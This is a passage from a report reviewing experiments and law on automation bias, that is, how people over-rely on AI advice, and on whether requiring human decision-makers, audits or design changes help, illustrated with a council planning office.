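These experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023 and mostly involved older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, and covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (−0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few experiments had tested the AI alone. Its confidence interval overlaps with that of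 the earlier −0.23, so the two are not clearly different. Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results this time, although the experiments that did so may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

The average includes some successes. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with advice from a language model scored about 10% higher than people or the model working separately, whichever did better. All three arrangements also used recommendations from a conventional stock-control algorithm, so the study did not test people or the language model without other help.

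### Letting people adjust a forecast

The researchers who named algorithm aversion later tested whether letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts would reduce it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, participants predicted how well school students had done in a maths test. They could earn a bonus from their own forecasts or from those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them within a limit. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea again with forecasts of hourly bicycle rentals.

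| Experiment | Participants in all groups | Chose the model if they could not adjust it | Chose it if they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores, adjustable by 10 percentiles | 288 in a laboratory | 32% | 76% |
| Test scores, adjustable by 2 percentiles | 816 online | 47% | 68% |
| Bicycle rentals, adjustable by 50 bicycles | 280 online | 51% | 74% |

People seemed to want some control but not much. In the online test-score experiment, hardly more people chose to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles (71%) than when the limit was 2. People who could adjust the forecasts were also more accurate, mainly because more of them used the model. In the bicycle experiment, the average error fell from 128 bicycles to 110 with limited adjustments and 100 with unlimited ones. The model's own average error was about 80, so most people would still have done better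 to use its forecasts unchanged.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found that letting people adjust an algorithm's recommendations can also reduce accuracy. Their 292 online participants chose between an algorithm's recommendation and another person's. They chose the algorithm 7 percentage points more often if they could adjust its recommendations, but they were less likely to intervene when those recommendations were at their worst, and their decisions became less accurate overall. This is compatible with the earlier result because, without the right to adjust, many people in the first experiments rejected the model, whereas Sele and Chugunova's participants had to follow whichever recommendation they chose. Letting people adjust a good model's forecasts therefore helps if they would otherwise ignore it, but it doesn't teach them to spot a bad forecast.

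The method takes little time, and people in a further test-score experiment were more satisfied when they could adjust the model. But none of these studies was designed to test professionals, and the test-score and bicycle forecasts came from statistical models rather than language models. In a planning office, the method would suit a forecast of car trips from a new estate, but it doesn't easily apply to a recommendation to approve or refuse.

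### Explaining the advice

Bohlen and colleagues also showed some participants charts of how weather and time of day affected the model's forecasts. Among participants who had to choose whether to use the model, 64% of those who saw the charts chose it, compared with 60% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the charts explained the model in general, not why it had made a particular forecast.

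*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations of individual AI answers. Online workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test, with help from RoBERTa, an early language model that classifies text but can't hold a conversation. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the words that had most influenced the answer reached 88%.

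Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. On the beer reviews and logic questions, they improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong, so overall accuracy barely changed. Bansal and colleagues note that earlier studies found benefits from explanations only where the AI was more accurate than people. In one of those studies, people classified 51% of hotel reviews correctly on their own, the AI 87%, and people working with the AI 75%. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more will raise their accuracy, even if they are no better at noticing its mistakes. This could also be why Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

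The researchers then gave people arguments for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Even so, on the beer reviews, 70% found the AI useful when it came with two-sided explanations written by a person, compared with 57% when they saw only its confidence. An office that chose a design by asking staff which they preferred could therefore end up with explanations that don't improve decisions.

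An explanation is more likely to help if it lets the user find mistakes faster. Suppose a tool flags an extension as too close to a neighbour's window. If it marks the two points it measured between, the planning officer can see at once if it measured to the wrong window. Written arguments for a recommendation, like those that did little to change Dutch police officers' trust, are harder to check.

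### Making a judgement before seeing the advice

If people anchor on the first answer they see, one remedy is to have them write down their own answer first. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* with 150 online participants in Spain. Participants read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated each defendant's likelihood of guilt as high, medium or low. For each case, they also saw an assessment supposedly from an AI system, which contradicted the statements in the last case. Half the participants made their judgement before seeing the assessment, and half made it afterwards.

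In that last case, 66% of those who judged first gave the right answer, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's wrong one. But the advantage largely disappeared once the first group saw the AI's assessment and had to confirm or change it. At that stage, 43% of the first group and 34% of the other gave the right answer, a difference that could be due to chance. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, also found no difference at this stage.

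Few people fully accepted the wrong assessment. In the first experiment, 17% did so, 39% gave the right answer, and the remaining 45% must have chosen "medium". They apparently noticed the conflict and compromised. A planning officer could similarly approve an extension with conditions when the evidence supports unconditional approval.

Other experiments have found more benefit in having people make a judgement before seeing the AI's. Agudo and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. When the AI was wrong, those who had answered first did better and followed it less than those who saw its answer immediately, though they still repeated some of its mistakes. In a study by Green and Chen, people estimating the risk that defendants would miss court or be rearrested were most accurate when they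 made one estimate before seeing the algorithm's and another afterwards. Judging first therefore seems to protect people's own thinking, but whether it improves the final decision may depend on how they respond when the AI's answer differs from theirs.

A milder prompt is to make the advice slightly harder to reach. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 100 online participants in the United States to answer 60 multiple-choice questions. Participants could click a button to see a language model's answer. On topics where they had outscored the model in a short quiz, some participants had to click a second button, which showed a reminder of both scores. These participants looked at fewer of the model's answers, and their accuracy hardly changed.

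They also looked at fewer answers on biology, although nobody had to click twice for that topic. The reminder may have lowered their opinion of the model in general. The quiz was also a rough guide to who needed help, because it had only five questions per topic. Someone who gets 60% of such questions right on average has about a one in three chance of getting at least four out of five. An office using this method could discourage people from seeking advice they need.

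### Showing how sure the AI is

An AI's stated confidence is quick to read and can help people choose which advice to check, but only if it is higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong. Suppose two planning tools each make 20 mistakes in 100 recommendations, and an officer has time to check 30 recommendations from either tool thoroughly. The first tool gives every recommendation 80% confidence, which matches its overall accuracy but doesn't help the officer choose what to check. A random 30 would contain about six mistakes. The second tool marks 30 recommendations as doubtful, and these include 15 of its 20 mistakes.

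*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested this difference using several AI advisers that were each right 66% of the time. Participants working with an adviser more often outperformed what either they or the AI achieved alone when the adviser's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The study measured this separation as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Its results imply that raising that chance from 60% to 90% would improve joint accuracy by about 6 percentage points relative to the better of the participant or the AI alone.

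Confidence displays may have made no difference on average in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review because it did not separate informative scores from uninformative ones. Bansal and colleagues had to correct RoBERTa's confidence scores before showing them to anyone, because the scores did not match how often the model was right. A council would need to check for the same mismatch on its own applications. It would also have to decide what "80% sure" means for questions with no agreed answer, such as whether an extension spoils a street.

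### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

A tool could also decline to advise when it is likely to be wrong. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how people respond to this. Their 455 online participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card, with advice the researchers had generated with the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. One group received advice on all eight decisions. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and then received no advice on two.

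Both groups received the same kind of advice on the last two decisions. Among the roughly 30% of participants who rated their own financial skills most highly, 53% of those who had previously received advice only some of the time switched to the AI's recommendation, compared with 38% of those who had received it every time. These self-rated experts also found the task less mentally tiring. Among everyone else, acceptance was 68% for those who had received advice some of the time and 73% for those who had always received it, a difference that could be due to chance.

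Withholding some advice seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing interest. When their first answer was wrong, those who received constant advice accepted the AI's correction 57% of the time early on and 41% later. For those whose AI sometimes gave no advice, the figures were 61% and 67%. Confidence mattered more than skill here, since people's actual accuracy did not predict who responded this way.

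The advice in the experiment was always right, so the results can't show whether withholding some advice makes people better at rejecting wrong advice. If it only makes confident people more receptive, they will accept more mistakes too. The researchers also withheld advice at random. A real tool that withheld advice on its weakest cases would give better advice on the rest, which should make accepting it safer.

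Skitka's students often missed events that their aid did not announce, and planning officers could similarly take a gap in a tool's report to mean that there is no problem. If a tool can't read the tree preservation orders near a site, it should therefore state that it has not checked them, so that the officer doesn't assume there are no protected trees.

### Sources, feedback and practice

Putting the source beside each claim should make checking quicker. An officer can compare a tool's account of a policy with the policy itself in less than a minute, but the source helps only if the officer looks at it. In Warren and colleagues' experiment with a small language model, the online workers who trusted the AI more looked less often. Checking the sources also won't show an officer what the tool left out, such as a serious objection raised in only one letter.

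Feedback can teach people how reliable a tool is, but in Jones and colleagues' experiments with language models, feedback also led participants to follow more of the mistakes made by a usually accurate assistant. A single accuracy figure could have the same effect, so separate figures for each kind of question would be more useful. Suppose a planning tool is right on 98% of distances and 70% of judgements about a street's character. If it answers equal numbers of each, its overall accuracy is 84%, which would make officers check distances too often and judgements about character too little.

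Practice may help most when people can recognise the AI's mistakes themselves. Bansal and colleagues told participants the correct answer after every question. On the book reviews, where people working alone could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes, explanations did not lead participants to accept more wrong answers. The researchers suggest that these participants had seen clear errors and learned to rely on the AI less.

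Ordinary work provides such lessons too rarely. If a tool is wrong 5% of the time, an officer who uses it on 20 applications has a 36% chance of seeing no mistakes. A council could instead prepare 20 past applications with agreed answers, plant six mistakes in the tool's advice of the kinds it usually makes, and discuss them with officers afterwards. Officers should also be told the tool's true error rate, or they may leave the course believing that it is wrong 30% of the time. This would take a few hours of each officer's time, plus the work of agreeing the answers. Councils should not expect too much from such training, since in the physicians' trial described earlier, wrong suggestions from a language model still misled doctors after 20 hours of general training in AI.

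### An example from a planning office

Suppose a planning officer is assessing a two-storey extension that might darken the kitchen next door. Under the council's guidance, an extension should not cross a line drawn at 45 degrees from the middle of a neighbour's kitchen window, unless the room has another good source of light. After visiting the site, the officer writes down a provisional view, on this issue alone, that the loss of light is acceptable because the extension looks shallow enough not to cross the line.

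The officer then opens the AI's view, which is that the loss of light is unacceptable because the extension crosses the line by 70 centimetres. Next to this, the tool displays the guidance, the drawing with the line marked on it, and a note that it has no information about other windows in the kitchen. The officer checks the drawing and finds that the AI is right about the line. But a photograph from the site visit shows a large glass door on the other side of the kitchen. The officer keeps the original conclusion for a different reason and records the door as a fact the tool lacked. If the photograph had shown a solid door, the officer should have changed the conclusion.

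Writing down a view before seeing the AI's answer protects the officer's judgement from a wrong recommendation, as it did for Agudo and colleagues' participants. That protection faded once participants saw the answer, so the officer also needs the drawing and the guidance to settle the disagreement. The tool provides material to check instead of an argument, because arguments led Bansal and colleagues' participants to agree with the AI's wrong answers as well as its right ones. Its statement about the missing windows is a limited form of declining to advise. The AI measures and the officer weighs the result, and Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis links this division of labour to better performance.

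The extra step need not take long if officers use it only for contested issues. If a council receives 2,000 applications a year and a quarter are contested, spending four minutes on each provisional view would take about 33 hours a year.

These findings come from separate experiments, mostly with online participants, so they can't show how well the steps would work together for planning officers. A council could find out by randomly assigning cases to this procedure or to the usual display, then counting how often officers who were wrong at first switched to correct AI advice, and how often officers who were right at first kept their answer when the AI was wrong. To detect a rise in the second rate from 70% to 80%, it would need about 290 such cases in each group. If ordinary work produced ten of these per 100 applications, as in the earlier example, each group would need about 2,900 applications.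 The council could reach 290 much sooner by using practice cases with planted mistakes in the AI's advice.

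## Does requiring a human decision-maker prevent over-reliance?

Few laws require a procedure as detailed as the one in the kitchen example. Most rules on AI in government require only that a person makes the final decision and can reject the AI's advice. They rely on that person to notice when the advice is wrong.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills and other official documents that set rules for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that there is little evidence people can do the checking these policies expect of them, and that the promise of checking makes it easier for governments to adopt tools they should not use at all.

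### Green's case against relying on human review

Rules against "solely" automated decisions are easy to avoid because any human involvement satisfies them if they are read literally. Giving officials real discretion doesn't solve the problem either, since they often use it badly. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. The seven documents that call for "meaningful" involvement don't define it precisely, but they suggest that officials should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. Green replied that officials in high-stakes work can usually disagree already, that explanations don't help people find errors, and that automation bias persists after training.

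Governments often adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions. This also makes human review difficult, and the difficulty grows as AI improves. The general doctors in Microsoft's study did far worse than the company's AI system, so they would struggle to spot the system's mistakes.

Green described a 2016 case, *State v. Loomis*, to show how human review can serve as an excuse for using a doubtful tool. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it has to be accurate and fair. Green argued that the court should have examined the score's accuracy and fairness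 more closely instead of trusting judges to make up for any faults.

### What human review can still achieve

Green's claim that people usually override algorithms badly is broader than the current evidence supports. It fits the bail judges better than the child protection staff in Colorado or at the Allegheny hotline, where Green acknowledged that staff had caught many wrong scores.

Some arguments for requiring a human decision-maker, such as legal responsibility, hold even if that person is no more accurate than the tool. If a named officer refuses permission for a house extension, the homeowner has someone to question and an appeal inspector can examine the officer's reasons.

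Another reason to require a human decision-maker is that people should be able to contest a decision. Green objected that a right to human review puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or money to use it. That is a serious weakness, but in a review after a complaint, unlike in routine checking, the applicant can supply a fact the tool never had, such as a corrected drawing. The reviewer then doesn't need to outperform the tool on the same information.

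People can also respond to circumstances that the tool's designers didn't foresee. Green accepts that treating individuals justly requires human judgement when a decision depends on ethics or context, as when a planning officer weighs one family's wish for another bedroom against a neighbour's loss of daylight. These are good reasons to keep officials in charge of some decisions, but they don't justify telling the public that an official's approval protects them from the tool's mistakes.

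### What European and British law requires

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. Providers must design "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). They must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias (Article 14(4)(b)) and to disregard, override or reverse the system's output (Article 14(4)(d)).

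These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed fields and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts. Systems in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

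Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it, since wrong suggestions misled even physicians with training in AI. Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that Article 14 makes the system's provider responsible for raising awareness, although some causes of automation bias lie in the organisation that uses the system. For example, a provider can add a warning to the screen but can't reduce an officer's caseload. Article 26 requires the organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, but it doesn't mention automation bias.

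Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

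A German credit case tested how much human involvement is needed to take a decision outside Article 22. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU judges reasoned that if only the bank's final step counted, companies could get around Article 22 by splitting the process between them.

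The ruling matters to public bodies that buy scores from outside suppliers, because an official's power to reject a score may not be enough if officials rarely use it. The judges did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Their reasoning also concerned separate companies, so how it applies to a tool that an authority runs itself is less clear.

The United Kingdom has kept its own version of the GDPR since leaving the EU, and its courts don't have to follow the SCHUFA ruling. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and are more permissive than the old rule, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Organisations can now automate more of their significant decisions,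 provided they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, in March 2026 and plans a statutory code. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) advises London councils that human review must be timely, competent and more than "a token gesture".

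All these rules depend on how people use the advice. Under Article 14, a regulator would need to know whether overseers can spot wrong output. Under the GDPR, a court would need to know how far the score determined the decision, and under the British rules, whether the official's involvement was meaningful. Job titles and written procedures don't show any of this, and authorities seldom collect the data that could. For example, there are no published figures on overrides from the PlanAssist trials.

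Practice already appears to fall short of the rules. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that the ICO contacted more than 30 employers about automated recruitment tools and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight.

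### What a 99% acceptance rate can hide

The easiest figure to collect is how often officials accept the AI's recommendation. Some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. Green objected that encouraging overrides doesn't make them correct. An office could meet a disagreement target by rejecting good advice at random.

Suppose three councils each receive 1,000 recommendations from an AI tool, and officers at each accept 990 of them. To find out whether the officers are checking the tool's advice, each council also gives them 30 practice cases with errors planted in it.

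| Council | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones officers rejected | Wrong ones officers accepted | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 10 | 2 | 25 of 30 |
| B | 60 | 0 | 60 | 3 of 30 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 of 30 |

Councils A, B and C all have an acceptance rate of 99%. Council A has an accurate tool and careful officers. Council B has a poor tool and officers who rarely check it, and the ten recommendations they rejected were all correct. Council C's officers check no better than B's, but its tool is so accurate that their poor checking has done little harm so far.

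Suppose independent experts reviewed a random 100 accepted recommendations from each council without seeing the tool's advice. They would find about six errors on average at Council B and usually none at A or C. Only the planted errors distinguish A from C, which could matter if a software update made C's tool less accurate. A council therefore needs the review to learn how many mistakes are getting through, and planted errors to learn whether its officers would catch the additional mistakes if the tool got worse.

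Planted errors must never affect a real applicant, so practice cases are safer than live ones. Officers may check more carefully if they recognise a test, which would make the results too favourable. The independent reviewers could also disagree about the right decision. Laux and Ruschemeier see the lack of an agreed right answer as a major obstacle to proving automation bias in court. In cases that involve disputed matters, such as a street's character, a council could plant only clear errors, such as a misquoted policy or a missing objection.

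### Who gets the blame?

Requiring a human decision-maker also affects who takes the blame when something goes wrong. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described operators of automated systems as a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that an operator can similarly take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and its makers.

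Green gives an example from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have looked for other evidence, but they had not chosen to introduce such an unreliable system.

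Adensamer and colleagues argue that people can be responsible for a decision only if they have the skills and knowledge to question the algorithm. They worked with the Vienna Chamber of Labour to develop guidelines and an online tool that help organisations map who is responsible for what when they introduce an algorithm. A council could use this map to make a manager, not the planning officer, answerable for buying a tool without testing it.

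It is unclear whether holding officials accountable makes them check advice more. In a simulator experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. But making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect in the study described earlier. Accountability can also encourage people to defer to advice in real decisions, as it may have among Kentucky's bail judges.

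Deferring to an AI tool can be rational for an official even when it is bad for the public. Suppose a planning officer thinks there is a 60% chance that the tool's advice is wrong, but expects twice as much blame for wrongly overriding it as for wrongly following it. If wrongly following the advice brings one unit of blame, the expected blame is 0.6 units for following it and 0.8 units (40% of two) for overriding it, so an officer who wanted to avoid blame would follow the advice despite thinking it is probably wrong.

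Many offices ask officials to give reasons only when they override the AI's advice. This may discourage careless overrides, but it also adds to the incentive to agree, because agreeing takes less work. A manager could reduce the imbalance by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where officials agreed.

### Alternatives to checking every case

Green proposed moving the main safeguard from the individual official to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to publish evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that staff can oversee it. Developers would first test people using the algorithm in a laboratory, starting with lay people and then professionals. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. The city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already follows a similar process to decide whether city departments can use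 surveillance technology.

Such tests would show whether officers catch the tool's mistakes before any applicant is harmed. They would be expensive for a small council, though several could share the cost. A laboratory test can't show how officers will behave after a year of routine use, and a major software update could make the results out of date. Green therefore recommended continued monitoring after adoption.

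Random audits could provide that monitoring. If a careful independent review takes 40 minutes, a council that receives 2,000 applications a year could review 150 of them in 100 hours. Reviewing all of them would take more than 1,300 hours. Audits reveal patterns, such as a tool's frequent misreading of basement plans, but they don't protect most of the people whose cases they leave out.

Appeals can correct individual decisions, but only if someone has the right to appeal and uses it. They work best alongside audits, because an audit can include the wrongly approved extensions that a neighbour can't appeal against.

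Some simple decisions may not need an official. Green suggested choosing between people and algorithms based on how much discretion a decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or entirely the algorithm | Mostly or entirely people, using the algorithm if research shows it helps |
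| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mostly or entirely people, using the algorithm if research shows it helps | People only |

A well-tested tool could check without human review that an application includes a site plan, since this needs little discretion, but deciding whether an extension would harm the character of a conservation area needs much more discretion. Automating the simple cases would give officers more time for the rest. Suppose a council has 667 hours a year to review AI recommendations on 2,000 applications, or 20 minutes each. If it automated decisions on the 1,200 simplest applications and used 40 hours to audit a sample of them, officers would have 47 minutes for each of the other 800.

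The main risk is that the tool sorts a difficult case into the simple group, where no officer will see it. A house may look ordinary on the drawings, but the site may have a protected tree that is missing from the digital record. The council could reduce this risk by sending officers any case that has missing data or an objection, and by checking a random sample of the automated decisions. It would also need to check that the law allows these decisions to be automated. Automating only approvals would spare applicants wrongful automatic refusals, but wrongful approvals could still harm neighbours.
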